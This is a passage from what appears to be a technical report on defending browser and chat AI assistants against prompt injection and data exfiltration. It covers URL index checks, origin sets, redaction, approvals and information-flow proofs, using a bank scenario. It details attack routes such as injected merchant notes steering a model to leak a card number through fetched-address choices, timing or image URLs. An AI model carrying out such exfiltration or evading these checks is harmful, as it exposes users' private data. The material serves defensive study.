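When an agent tries to open a web address, OpenAI checks whether that exact address was already public. It keeps an index of addresses found by its crawler, a program that explores public web pages without access to anyone's conversations or accounts. An address that was public independently of a conversation is much less likely to contain the user's private data.

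When an agent tries to load a page or image automatically, the software checks whether the address is in the index. If it is, the agent can load it. Otherwise, the software either prompts the agent to try a different site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation. A shop's general returns page would probably pass, but the same address with the customer's card number in the query would not, even though the host is the same.

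OpenAI's index check differs from Anthropic's rule for new or private addresses. An unlisted page in an operator's tool result can pass Anthropic's check but would fail OpenAI's if the crawler had never seen it. Addresses that the user types are a partial exception because, as Embrace The Red understands it, ChatGPT treats them as safe for the rest of the chat.

OpenAI calls the wider mechanism Safe Url. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, it applies to page visits and bookmarks in the Atlas browser, and to searches and page visits in Deep Research, which compiles reports from the web. Similarly, ChatGPT apps and Canvas, a workspace for writing and code, run in a sandbox that detects unexpected communications and asks the user for consent.

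The check aims only to stop an agent from quietly leaking user-specific data through a URL it fetches. OpenAI says the check doesn't guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions, or that the site won't try to deceive the user. The agent can still open and read a malicious page if it is already in the index.

Some information can still leak through addresses. Embrace The Red, drawing on OpenAI's technical paper, notes that an attacker with many indexed pages can learn something from which ones the agent opens. The researcher suggests making this harder by keeping temporary copies of pages or refusing to visit the same address twice in a session. Adoption may also be uneven, since OpenAI's earlier protection was missing from its macOS and iOS apps. The researcher still considers the new check a significant improvement.

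### Agent Origin Sets in Chrome

Under browsers' same-origin policy, a script on one origin (a combination of scheme, host and port number) generally can't read pages from another. An agent that works across several sites can carry data over that boundary. The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* demonstrates this attack with ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode. It also reports finding the preconditions for the same attack in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, if a prompt injection succeeds.

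*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's Agent Origin Sets. For each task, a gating function selects the relevant origins. The agent can read from origins in the read-only set, and can also click and type on those in the read-writable set. If a page contains a frame from an unlisted origin, such as an advertisement, Chrome withholds that frame from the model. Data from the permitted origins can go only to the writable ones.

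Suppose a customer asks Chrome's agent to find a shop's returns policy and then fill in the shop's returns form. The policy site could be in the read-only set and the form site in the read-writable set, with the customer's email account in neither. A hidden instruction on the policy page then couldn't make the agent open the email account unless the gating function approved it.

When the agent tries to visit an origin outside its readable set, a variant of the critic model described earlier checks whether the visit fits the task. Like the critic, this variant receives no untrusted web content. Chrome also runs a deterministic check on model-generated URLs and permits only known, public ones.

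Agent Origin Sets apply fixed enforcement to a list of origins that changes from task to task. This is more flexible than an operator's fixed list but less predictable, since the gating function may select the wrong origins for a task. The sets also can't separate text within one origin. If a merchant note appears on the bank's page, the agent receives it with everything else from `bank.example`.

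Parker says the first version tracked only the read-writable set and did not yet have a separate category for reading. Google planned to adjust the system after seeing how it affected people's tasks. Google also pairs the sets with other controls, such as asking for confirmation before the agent visits a banking site.

### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that turns off or limits many of the features an attacker could use to extract data. OpenAI introduced it for enterprise, education and healthcare plans in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). The company intends it for people who face unusual risk, such as executives and security teams, and says most users don't need it.

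With the setting on, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. An attacker can still get the model to write private data into a URL, but the attacker's server never receives it. Because the pages are stored copies, search results may be old or missing.

OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists the other restrictions. Deep Research and agent mode, in which ChatGPT operates websites, are unavailable. ChatGPT can't retrieve images from the web or download files for analysis, and users can't allow code made in Canvas to access the network. Memory, manual file uploads, image generation and conversation sharing still work. The setting doesn't change whether OpenAI may train on a user's conversations, and it doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has its own domain allowlist.

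How Lockdown Mode treats connected apps depends on the type of account. For personal accounts, it blocks live access and write actions that conflict with its protections. In managed workspaces, administrators choose which apps and actions remain available. OpenAI advises them not to enable untrusted apps, and to avoid write actions in trusted apps if an attacker might see the result. For example, an agent that comments on a shared document could leak data to anyone who can read the comments, without opening a URL. OpenAI rates reading from trusted apps as a medium risk because it can expose private data to the agent, which could then leak it elsewhere.

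OpenAI says the mode substantially reduces the risk of exfiltration but can't guarantee to prevent it. Enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques could still let data out. The mode also doesn't stop prompt injections from reaching the model. An injection in a stored page or uploaded file could still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer.

The bank could use stored pages on a smaller scale. Its server could download listed shops' returns policies every night, and the page-fetch tool could read only those copies. No request to a shop would then depend on a customer's question or a merchant's note, although a policy might be a day out of date. The bank would still have to filter links and images in the assistant's replies.

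## How deny selectors and browser-side redaction work, from product documentation

Deny selectors and browser-side redaction can act while the assistant's script is still collecting the page context, unlike tool approval and URL allowlists. A deny selector identifies an element by its label or position, whereas redaction mostly identifies text by what it looks like.

### Leaving an element out of the page context

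GuideKit is a toolkit for adding an AI assistant to a website. According to GuideKit's *Privacy & Security*, the scanner that builds the page context skips any element that a developer marks with the attribute `data-guidekit-ignore`, along with everything inside it. GuideKit recommends the attribute for password fields, internal admin controls and content that should not influence the model's answers. The bank could therefore use it to keep the card number from the provider and merchants' text from the model.

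Brainfish makes a support assistant that can observe and learn from visitors' sessions. It provides three class names that limit what the software captures. The first removes a whole section from recordings and screenshots. The second replaces text with asterisks, so the software can still detect that something is there. The third leaves an input box visible but stops the software from recording changes to it.

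Alibaba's *page-agent* is an open-source script that puts an assistant inside a web page. Its optional `transformPageContent` hook lets developers write a function that edits the page's text before the script sends it to the model. Without that function, the script sends the text unedited.

Palo Alto Networks' *Webpage Element Removal* describes a blunter method in Prisma Browser, which companies use to control what their employees do on the web. An administrator supplies CSS selectors, and the browser removes the matching elements before it displays the page. One suggested use is removing AI tools built into websites, such as Grok on X, so that employees don't type confidential data into them. The bank couldn't remove merchant notes this way, because customers need to see them. Its script has to leave the page unchanged and omit the notes only from the copy it sends.

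Hiding an element with the CSS rule `display: none` protects its text less than removing the element, because a hidden element stays in the DOM. If the assistant's script reads the page through `innerText`, it gets roughly the text the browser displays, but if it uses `textContent` or copies the HTML, it also gets the hidden text.

### Forbidding a click

GuideKit keeps a separate list of elements that its assistant may not click. The list covers submit buttons on payment forms, links to other domains (which the operator can change) and any element with the attribute `data-guidekit-deny-click`. The assistant may still read the label of a button it can't click, and the label may help it explain to the customer where to click.

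The rule applies to GuideKit's click tool. Many web forms also submit when someone presses Enter in a text box, so an operator whose assistant can type as well as click should test both actions.

With page-agent, the script numbers every interactive element on the page, and the model picks one by number. The developer can pass in a list of blocked elements, `interactiveBlacklist`, or a list of permitted ones. In version 1.1.0, both settings take element objects, not selectors. To block the bank's freeze button, a developer would have to find it with `#freeze-card` and then pass in the result. Many modern pages redraw parts of themselves as data changes, and a redrawn button can be a new object that isn't on the list. The developer would then have to rebuild the list.

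In *Show HN*, a post on the forum Hacker News, page-agent's developer calls the risk "pretty manageable" when a site's owner embeds the script and combines these lists with suitable instructions to the model. No test supports this judgement. The package also has an experimental tool, off by default, that lets the model run scripts. If an operator turns it on, a list of blocked elements cannot be relied on to stop a script from pressing a button directly.

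Blocking a button doesn't remove a user's permission to perform the action. Palo Alto Networks suggests removing GitHub's "Delete Repository" button for junior developers, but explains that this changes only how the page looks. A developer with permission to delete could still do so by another route. At the bank, page-agent and similar scripts also act inside the customer's logged-in session, so the assistant's clicks look like the customer's to the bank's server. If the assistant must never freeze a card, the bank can make the server require something the assistant doesn't have, such as a code sent to the customer's phone.

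### Three selectors on the bank's page

Suppose the bank writes these rules for its account page:

- `.card-number` may not enter the page context.
- `#payments .note`, which matches every merchant note inside the payments table, may not enter it either.
- `#freeze-card` may enter the page context, but the assistant may not click it.

The rules work on the day the bank writes them. Later changes to the page can undo them:

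| Change to the page | What the rules now do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A redesign renames the class `card-number` to `card-digits` | `.card-number` matches nothing | The card number goes to the provider |
| The payments table gets a new column, "message from the shop", with the class `shop-message` | `#payments .note` still hides only the old notes | The model reads new text written by outsiders |
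| A "replace card" button appears next to the freeze button | `#freeze-card` blocks only the freeze button | The assistant can order a new card |

None of these changes causes an error, because a selector that matches nothing is still valid. The customer sees a normal page, and the assistant answers at least as well as before.

The bank's script can catch the first failure by counting the matches for `.card-number` and sending no page context if there are none. The same check would be wrong for merchant notes, since a new customer may have no payments and therefore no notes to match. Marking elements in the page's own code is more reliable than keeping a list of class names elsewhere. If the developers put GuideKit's ignore attribute on the entire payments table, it automatically covers the new column. The assistant could then get payments from the transactions tool, provided the bank's server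 removes the merchant notes from the tool's results.

When an administrator clicks an element in Prisma Browser's selector tool, the tool produces a selector that the administrator can trim at either end. An exact selector might match only the fourth cell of the first payment. Trimming it to the more general `#payments td` hides every cell, including the dates and amounts that the assistant needs.

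Operators often discover only after launch that they missed a field. The same problem arises with Cobrowse's software, which lets a company's support staff view a customer's screen. *Web*, Cobrowse's guide to redaction on websites, explains how operators can limit a selector to certain addresses and add selectors later through an online dashboard. This helps them hide a missed field sooner after finding it, but they can't recall data that has already been sent.

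### Frames and shadow elements

An iframe displays one web page inside another. Companies often use one to embed a payment provider's card form. A selector that runs on the outer page can't reach content inside an iframe or shadow elements, and Palo Alto Networks says its selector tool can't target either.

A deny rule that can't reach inside frames is dangerous when the assistant's reading script can. According to its developer, the in-page version of page-agent skips iframes, shadow elements and canvas drawings, so text there doesn't reach the model through page-agent. Skipping these elements also means the assistant misses information, such as the transaction amounts that assistants garbled on Chase's site.

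Chrome includes or withholds each embedded frame as a whole. Chromium's *common quality data.proto* (2023), from the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, defines the format in which Chrome describes a page to its AI features. The format includes the content of embedded frames, but it also lets Chrome replace a frame with a short record that the content was withheld because the frame came from a different site or origin. This method doesn't depend on class names, but it removes useful frames along with risky ones.

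PixieBrix makes agent-browser-shield, a free browser extension that cleans up pages for AI agents. Its *Rules reference* lists an experimental rule that hides every frame from another origin until the user clicks to reveal it. The rule is off by default because it would break payment forms, login windows and videos.

### Listing what the model may read

A deny list lets through anything that nobody thought to block. GuideKit also allows developers to send only what they choose, by using the `setPageContext` function to write the page description that the model receives.

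*Client extractors*, from the documentation of a chatbot package for the web framework Laravel, describes small functions, called extractors, that the developer writes to read one thing each, such as the text the visitor has selected. When the visitor sends a message, the widget runs only the extractors on that chatbot's list. The server signs this list when it produces the page, and later rejects any message containing data from an extractor not on it. By default, each extractor can run for up to 250 milliseconds and send up to 8,192 bytes. The visitor sees a small label showing what the widget read, but only after the message has been sent.

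When a new field appears on the bank's page, an allowlist of this kind leaves it out until somebody writes or changes an extractor. If the bank forgets to do this, the assistant can't answer a question and a customer will probably complain, whereas a forgotten deny rule produces no complaint.

The protection depends on how precisely the extractors select data. The documentation's example reads an entire checkout form and sends every field in it. If the shop later added a card number to that form, the extractor would send that too, with no change to the list. An extractor limited to the two or three fields it needed would avoid this.

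Cobrowse offers a middle option that it calls "private by default". The operator redacts `body`, the element that contains the whole visible page, and then names the parts to reveal. This keeps the convenience of selectors, but a field that nobody considered stays redacted.

Neither kind of list makes the permitted text safe for the model to read. *Client extractors* warns that a hostile string in a customer note could still get the model to call tools with arguments the attacker chose. The product labels page text as untrusted and tells the model to treat it as data, but the documentation calls these soft defences. It firmly advises keeping page extractors and tools that change things in separate chatbots. Under that advice, the bank's assistant could read the payments table or have the refund tool, but not both.

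The package also puts extracted text into the user's message. If an operator combined it with Anthropic's web fetch tool, the tool would by default be allowed to fetch any URL in that text.

### When an agent might ignore the mark

The bank controls both the page and the assistant, so it can ensure that its own script follows the marks it puts on the page. If a customer instead uses an agent built into the browser, the bank can only request that the agent follow them.

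Browser makers and web developers discussed this in November 2025 at a meeting of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. The draft minutes, *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (W3C, 2025), record a participant's objection that an agent may sometimes do better to ignore a page's hints. An accessibility agent, for example, might have to ignore "sensitive data" marks to do what its user asked. A blind customer may want to hear a card number read aloud, but the bank would mark that number as sensitive.

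Another participant replied that marking content must be combined with real redaction, so that the agent can't find the content. Someone else objected that website owners would misuse this, because publishers have reasons to hide articles from agents, which would then have reasons to ignore the marks. He thought marking a single field as sensitive was a different case.

Participants also disagreed about whether marks would help attackers find valuable data. One argued that marks help defenders more, because a defender has to protect every sensitive item, while an attacker needs to find only one and will manage without marks. Another pointed out that a browser can't tell an honest site's marks from a malicious site's, so a shop could mark the real price as unsafe and steer agents to a higher one. A third wanted agents to see exactly what people see, because otherwise nobody could diagnose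 an attack.

The people at the meeting didn't settle any of this. The bank can make its own assistant obey an ignore mark, but other companies' assistants can disregard it.

### Redaction, step by step

Deny selectors can't block a card number that a customer types into the chat, or that a shop types into a note the assistant is allowed to read. Redaction searches the text for the number itself, such as the one in a customer's question "Is 4111 1111 1111 1111 still my active card?"

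1. The software searches the text for sensitive values and finds the card number.
2. If two detectors have matched overlapping pieces of text, it merges them.
3. It replaces the number with a placeholder, such as `CARD_1`. If the same number appears again, it uses the same placeholder, so the model can tell that both mentions refer to one card.
4. It keeps a private table that links `CARD_1` to the real number.
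5. It sends the edited question to the model, which might answer: "Yes, CARD_1 is active."
6. It looks up the placeholder in the table and shows the customer the real number.

*Redacting Personal Data* (2026) describes this sequence for a company's own service, which runs the redactor just before calling the model. The provider and the service's logs then receive only placeholders. Browser-side redaction runs the same steps on the customer's device, so the number doesn't reach the chatbot's own server either. *Casper* (2024) showed that this is practical with a browser extension that filters prompts to ChatGPT in three layers on the user's device.

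The first step is the hardest, and software has several ways to do it:

| Method | What it could find at the bank | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Field type | The contents of a password box | A card number displayed as ordinary text |
| Match with known records | The logged-in customer's name and card number | Details of anyone else |
| Pattern | Any run of 16 digits | A person's name, which has no fixed form |
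| Pattern and checksum | A run of digits that could be a real card number | A card number with a typing error |
| Small language model | A stranger's name in a merchant note | Names and phrases it doesn't recognise |

*Redacting Personal Data* combines known records, patterns, and a small model that recognises names. Using known records suits the bank well because the bank already knows whose page it is. *PrivWeb* uses a language model on the user's device to find personal details. It hides less sensitive details by default and lists them in a panel, where the user can change the setting. For highly sensitive details, it pauses the agent and asks the user.

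String matching misses some private facts. *Casper* points out that a prompt can reveal sensitive information without any personal identifier or telltale keyword. For example, a customer who asks whether the bank offers payment breaks during chemotherapy has disclosed an illness, and removing the customer's name changes little if the provider can link the question to an account.

### Putting the real value back

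Restoring a value is simple when the model copies the placeholder exactly. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) restores only exact matches, and writes its placeholders with rare bracket characters so they don't match text the user typed. *PromptGraph* (2026) adds a second check against private details stored with each entry. If the model alters or invents a placeholder, the software leaves it unchanged. The customer may then see a placeholder in the answer, which is better than seeing the wrong person's data.

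Placeholders cause more trouble for agents that call tools. According to *SlotGuard* (2026), an agent may mistake a placeholder for a missing value, or copy it into a command or web address that requires a different format. At the bank, the model might tell a customer that the card number is missing from the account.

The bank's software should restore values only in the text that the customer reads, and never inside an address. Otherwise, a malicious merchant note could get the model to write `CARD_1` into the address of an image, and the customer's browser would put the real number into that address and send it.

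Browser Use, a toolkit for building browser agents, hides secret values from the model and fills them in when the agent completes a web form. In an earlier design, the model saw only placeholders, and the software put the real values into form fields after the model had replied. Browser Use's *sensitive data* documentation describes the current design, in which the model gets only the names of secrets, such as "password", and a function that types the secret with a given name. The operator can tie a secret to a domain, which works as a small URL allowlist for that secret. The software then checks the address of the frame that is about to receive the keystrokes, and types nothing if it can't establish which frame that is.

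Browser Use also searches for copies of a secret in other forms, including reversed text and several common encodings, before returning results to the model. Its documentation still warns that the design is not a sandbox, because code that the model writes can read the stored values.

### A checksum for card numbers

A pattern for 16 digits would also match many order numbers and tracking codes. To reduce such false alarms, redaction software commonly applies the Luhn checksum, which card numbers are designed to pass:

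1. Start at the right-hand digit and move left, doubling every second digit.
2. If a doubled digit is greater than 9, subtract 9.
3. Add up all the digits. The number passes if the sum is a multiple of 10.

The number 4111 1111 1111 1111 is a standard test number that belongs to no customer:

| | First four | Second four | Third four | Last four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
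| After doubling | 8 1 2 1 | 2 1 2 1 | 2 1 2 1 | 2 1 2 1 |
| Sum | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The total is 12 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 30, so the number passes. If the last digit were 2, the total would be 31 and the number would fail. For any first 15 digits, only one of the ten possible final digits passes, so the checksum removes about nine in ten false alarms among random 16-digit codes.

The same strictness can cause a leak. Card companies wanted the checksum to detect typing mistakes, so it catches every single-digit error. If a customer mistypes one digit of a real 16-digit card number, the number fails the checksum, the software doesn't redact it, and 15 correct digits go to the provider.

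Page layout can defeat the check. Some sites put each group of four digits in a card number in its own element, for example to control the spacing. The DOM then holds "4111", "1111", "1111" and "1111" as separate text nodes (unbroken pieces of text). Software that scans one text node at a time never has all 16 digits to run the checksum on. The model receives all four groups in order and can easily read them as one number.

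Chrome's page format also keeps text from different DOM nodes separate, so a detector that read it one node at a time would have the same weakness. Joining neighbouring pieces before scanning solves the problem, but can create false matches when two unrelated numbers are adjacent. A hook like the one in page-agent receives the page's content as a single string, so a pattern is more likely to match the full card number, but it must still allow for any spaces, line breaks or tags between the groups of digits. The bank can avoid relying on a pattern by adding the `.card-number` class to the element that contains all four groups and excluding that element.

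### Default rules in two products

Agent-browser-shield comes with 28 rules, most of them on by default. One replaces phone numbers, US social security numbers and card numbers that pass the Luhn checksum. Another replaces credentials such as access tokens and private keys. Both search the page's text nodes and replace matches with placeholders. If they check each node separately, they would miss a card number split across four elements. The default rule for personal data doesn't list names, home addresses, account balances or email addresses. PixieBrix's *Agent Browser Shield*, the extension's page in the Chrome Web Store, describes it as an alpha release, an early version for testing.

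Other default rules work like a large shared set of deny selectors. The extension hides customer reviews on Amazon, Walmart and sites that label reviews in a standard way, but keeps the star ratings. It also hides comment threads on several well-known platforms. For advertisements, it uses about 13,000 selectors from EasyList, a list that volunteers maintain for ad blockers. It hides the matching elements with `display: none`, which leaves them in the DOM. Maintainers can keep a shared list up to date for popular sites, but they can't know that the fourth column of one bank's payments table contains text by outsiders.

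Prisma Browser has a masking control for companies, separate from its element removal. According to Palo Alto Networks' *WebPage Data Masking*, an administrator chooses personal data, payment card data or a custom pattern, and the browser masks matching text on web pages. The browser can leave up to four characters visible at the start or end. With the last four visible, the test number would end in 1111, so someone could still tell two cards apart.

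Unlike element removal, this control reaches into frames, but only when the address of the tab or frame matches the administrator's rule. It works in the full desktop browser but not in the company's extension or mobile version. Administrators can let employees dismiss a warning and see the data. That is reasonable when an employee needs a customer's phone number, but an assistant reading the page could presumably then read the number too.

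### Screenshots

Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, an analysis of Anthropic's browser extension, lists three ways for a page to reach the model: a simplified tree of its elements, its extracted text, and a screenshot. Redacting the first two does not redact the screenshot. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* confirms that anything visible in a tab where Claude is working becomes part of the conversation, and recommends not using the extension on sensitive sites. For logins, Anthropic offers a connection to the password manager 1Password, which fills in the password without passing it to the model.

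Browser Use's documentation also states, "Screenshots are not redacted." If the agent types a secret into a field that displays its contents, the model can read it from the next screenshot. The documentation for the earlier version advised developers to turn off the model's vision when handling sensitive data.

To redact an image, software has to know where on the screen each sensitive value appears. In January, Lin (2026) proposed a change to Chromium, *Redact sensitive payment fields from screenshots using APC*, that takes the positions of payment fields from Chrome's description of the page. One reviewer noticed that if a field's position was missing, the redaction would "silently fail", and suggested logging an error. He also asked which kinds of field should count, since text boxes obviously hold card details but tick boxes probably don't. The change was still under review on 5 February.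 It concerned form fields, so it would not have redacted a card number that a bank displays as ordinary text.

Android's approach is coarser and doesn't need the exact positions of sensitive fields. On recent versions, Chromium can mark a view that contains payment or login fields as sensitive, and the operating system then redacts the entire view during screen sharing and recording. This is harder to get wrong, but an agent that relied on the image couldn't see the rest of the view.

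Another option is to change the page before taking the screenshot. *PrivWeb* anonymises private details on the interface itself. Similarly, agent-browser-shield writes placeholders into the page, and these should appear in later screenshots. The customer may also see the altered page.

The bank's assistant can work without images, as Alibaba's *Page Agent* does by reading and operating a page from its text alone. With a similar design, the bank would have to check only the text that leaves the browser and any screenshots customers upload to the chat.

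## What can be proved about the four controls

### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure it would not pass the data to the program's owner. He noted that wrong answers reveal a program that does its job badly, but a program that leaks data usually leaves no evidence. *Silent Egress* (2026) reports the same problem in language-model agents. Network traffic showed private data leaving through tool calls, which a test that only checked the agents' replies would have missed.

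Lampson listed several ways a program can leak data. The program can write the data to a file that its owner reads later. It can encode the data in its bill, which the owner has to see, and even a bill in a restricted form can carry a few bits or tens of bits. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. The program can also vary how heavily it uses the machine, so that another program on the same machine can detect the slowdowns. This last channel is noisy, which makes sending a message take longer, but a sender with a suitable code can get a message through any channel whose effect isn't zero.

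A program that holds a secret and can affect anything an outsider observes can leak the secret. Total isolation, which forbids the program to call any other program, would prevent this, but Lampson thought it quite impractical. He instead proposed masking, which lets the customer set in advance everything outsiders can observe, including the bill and the load on the machine. To keep what they observe at those settings, the operating system may have to slow the program down or make unnecessary disk reads. A customer who finds this too expensive can accept some leakage and limit its rate.

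Lampson assumes that the attacker controls the program. The bank's attacker writes only a merchant note, but nobody can rule out that the model will obey it, so a proof has to assume that the attacker controls the model.

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) takes up the idea of limiting the rate at which hidden data can leak. A list of permitted destinations doesn't check whether an innocent-looking message has data hidden in its layout or timing. Metere tested a filter against fifteen hiding methods, and it removed all the hidden data except what an image's average brightness could carry, which it held to a stated limit. The result covers only those fifteen methods, and Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

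### Labels on data

Information-flow control labels data and enforces rules about where data with each label may go. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), most systems label data as trusted or untrusted, depending on who could have written it, and as public or secret, depending on who may read it. When software combines two pieces of data, the result inherits the restrictions on both. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

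*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that applies such labels to tool calls. Ordinary code checks two rules before each call. The trust rule allows a consequential call, such as a refund, only if everything that influenced it is trusted. The secrecy rule allows a call to send data out only if everyone who can read the destination may also read the data.

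At the bank, the card number is secret and a merchant note is untrusted. Once both are in the model's input, everything the model writes counts as both secret and untrusted, because nobody can reliably tell which part of the input shaped which part of the output. The trust rule then blocks every refund, and the secrecy rule blocks every request to a shop's website.

An assistant like that would be nearly useless, so FIDES can store an untrusted tool result in a variable and show the planning model only the variable's name. A separate model without tools can read the contents and return an answer of a fixed type, such as yes or no. A merchant who corrupts a yes-or-no answer controls one bit. The operator may accept this, though it can be enough to decide whether a refund goes ahead.

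Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which means that no secret value flows directly into anything an outsider can see. The proof assumes that the labels are right and every tool call passes through the check. If the bank marked its whole transactions table as trusted because it came from the bank's own database, the merchant notes would pass as trusted too. FIDES treats user messages as trusted and public unless the operator chooses other labels, so by default it doesn't guard against a cheating customer or protect a card number that a customer types into the chat.

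Explicit secrecy doesn't cover what an outsider can infer from the agent's choices. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a minimal example. A model without tools answers a question about an attacker's email and the user's private notes, and the agent then sends the attacker a 1 or a 0, depending on the answer. Both digits are public constants, so every label check passes, but a corrupted answer can make the digit reveal something about the notes. A stronger property, noninterference, requires that nothing an outsider observes depends on a secret. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible tool call after the agent had read secret data.

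This gap shows up in tests. With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated attacks. But *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that led an agent to the attacker's site, offered it a choice of links, and inferred private information from the ones it followed. FIDES and three other defences barely reduced how much information these attacks recovered.

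### Shutting off a tool before untrusted text arrives

Noninterference would also rule out agents that work as intended. Dongol gives the example of an assistant that sends its user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. Noninterference forbids this because the calendar is private, even though the user wants it sent.

Dongol therefore compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent, which follows the same plan under the same checks but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if an attacker can use it to tell two secrets apart only when the reference agent would also let the attacker tell them apart. By this definition, an injected email that extracts a private reset code causes a leak, because the reference agent never sends the code. Extracting the calendar this way doesn't count as a leak, because an ordinary meeting request would have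 extracted it too.

The definition can be too permissive. Suppose the task lets an attacker guess a secret and learn whether the guess was right. For any two secrets, some guess tells them apart, so the definition would count an injection that reveals the entire secret as secure. Dongol also defines a stricter version that avoids this problem, and the theorem below satisfies it.

Suppose an agent reads an attacker's email and a secret, and at some point ordinary code takes away its tool for sending messages. What the attacker can get depends on when that happens:

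| When the agent loses the tool | What an injected call can still send |
|---|---|
| After reading the email and then the secret | The secret, and anything already in memory |
| After reading the email but before the secret | Anything already in memory |
| Before reading the email | Nothing |

Dongol's main theorem generalises the last row. If the code permanently revokes, when the agent first reads untrusted text, every tool that an injection could call, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan. The proof checker Isabelle/HOL verified this theorem and the paper's others.

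The theorem requires that each injection be a single call and that the model obey on a schedule that doesn't depend on the secret or the checks' verdicts. It also assumes that the attacker sees the content and order of messages, but not their timing or the refused calls. If an injection can run several steps, the operator must also discard any changes it makes to the agent's data and restrict what the agent reads, because the choice of page can reveal a secret to whoever runs the pages. In a long conversation, the operator may restore the agent's tools only in a fresh session that clears everything the model retains from untrusted text. A chatbot fails this condition if outsiders' text can reach its memory.

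The theorem doesn't cover the bank's assistant as it stands, because the assistant's model chooses each call after reading the result of the last one, while Dongol's agents fix their plan before reading anything untrusted. For the theorem to apply, the bank would have to draw up the plan from the customer's question alone, without the merchant notes in the page context, and shut off the page-fetch tool before the transactions tool returned any notes. Even then, the theorem covers only leaks, so it doesn't rule out unwanted actions such as refunds. Relative security also doesn't measure usefulness, since a check that refuses every call satisfies it.

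### Approving a tool or an exact call

An approval lets the agent use a tool after reading untrusted text. In another of Dongol's examples, an assistant reads an email, asks its user Alice to approve a reply, and sends it once she approves.

If Alice approves the sending tool, her approval covers the next message, whatever it contains. An instruction in the email she is answering can get the model to send out her private data before the planned reply. The code allows this message and then blocks the reply because the approval has been used up.

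If Alice approves the exact text, the code blocks anything else. Dongol proves that the attacker then receives each approved reply and nothing more, provided that the injection only tries to send messages and the model eventually stops obeying it. OpenAI's API is similar because each approval refers to one request with its arguments. ChatGPT's "Always allow" is looser than even the single-use tool approval that leaks in Dongol's example.

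Approval of the exact text can still leak to an attacker who observes timing. Suppose the injection makes the model try to send the private data just before the planned reply:

- If the private data differs from the approved reply, the code refuses the attempt, and the reply goes out at its planned moment.
- If the private data happens to equal the approved reply, the code allows the attempt. The reply goes out one step early, and the code refuses the planned copy.

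The attacker receives the same single message in both cases, but its arrival time reveals whether the private data matches it. This leak is small, and timing is hard to read in practice. In tests with four possible answers, Liang and colleagues decoded the agents' delays correctly in 58.6 per cent of the trials that produced a signal, compared with 93.8 per cent when they decoded the choice of address. However, even a small or noisy leak violates a guarantee that no private data will leak.

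A refusal also reveals one of the user's private settings to an attacker if the refusal depended on that setting and an error message shows the attacker that the code refused the call.

Limiting the number of calls has the same weakness as approving a tool, because the limit doesn't determine which call uses up the allowance. With an allowance of one message, Dongol's agent leaks if the injected message goes first, but is secure if the plan sends its own message before the agent reads the email.

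### Five fetches for a card number

A URL allowlist can block every unlisted address and still let data out through the assistant's choice among the listed ones. Suppose the bank permits 1,024 exact addresses, and an attacker can see which one the assistant fetches, perhaps because all the addresses are pages on one shop's website. Each fetch can then carry log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of data.

A 16-digit card number has only 15 free digits, because the Luhn checksum determines the last. That leaves 10¹⁵ possible numbers, so specifying one takes log₂ 10¹⁵, or about 49.8 bits. Five fetches carry 50 bits, which is enough to send the card number even though none of the five addresses contains any part of it.

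The number of fetches depends on how many addresses the attacker can distinguish:

| Permitted addresses | Bits per fetch | Fetches for a card number |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50 |
| 36 | 5.2 | 10 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 5 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 3 |

A list with a single address can also leak, though it doesn't appear in the table because it offers no choice of address. Dongol describes an agent that is allowed to fetch only one newsletter. An injection can make the fetch depend on a secret, so an attacker who can tell whether the fetch happened learns one bit.

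The calculation assumes that the injection works, that the model turns the number into choices without error, that the tool permits five fetches, and that the attacker sees them in order. It also assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the card number beforehand, which favours the bank. The first six or eight digits of a card number identify the issuer. An attacker who knows the first six needs only the other nine free digits, about 29.9 bits, so three fetches are enough.

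The remaining assumptions favour the attacker. Embrace The Red points out that browsers cache pages, which can hide repeat visits, and that requests may arrive out of order. These obstacles have little effect. If the assistant can't visit an address twice, five fetches in a known order can still distinguish about 1.11 × 10¹⁵ numbers, which is enough. If the order is also unknown, five fetches distinguish only about 9.3 × 10¹², but a sixth raises this to about 1.6 × 10¹⁵. Errors by the model would require further fetches.

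A limit on fetches protects long secrets better than short ones. With 1,024 addresses and two fetches, an attacker could narrow a card number to about a billion possibilities. The same two fetches would reveal a four-digit PIN, which holds 13.3 bits, and one fetch would reveal whether a customer had missed a loan payment.

If the page-fetch tool reads only nightly copies of the listed pages, the choice of page never reaches the shop. This is Lampson's masking applied to web addresses. Liang and colleagues tested a related defence, in which the agent gathers a fixed amount of material and makes its choice locally. The defence lowered their attack's score for reconstructing users' questions from 0.89 to 0.39, where 1 would be perfect, so some information still got out.

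### A reviewer who catches nine in ten

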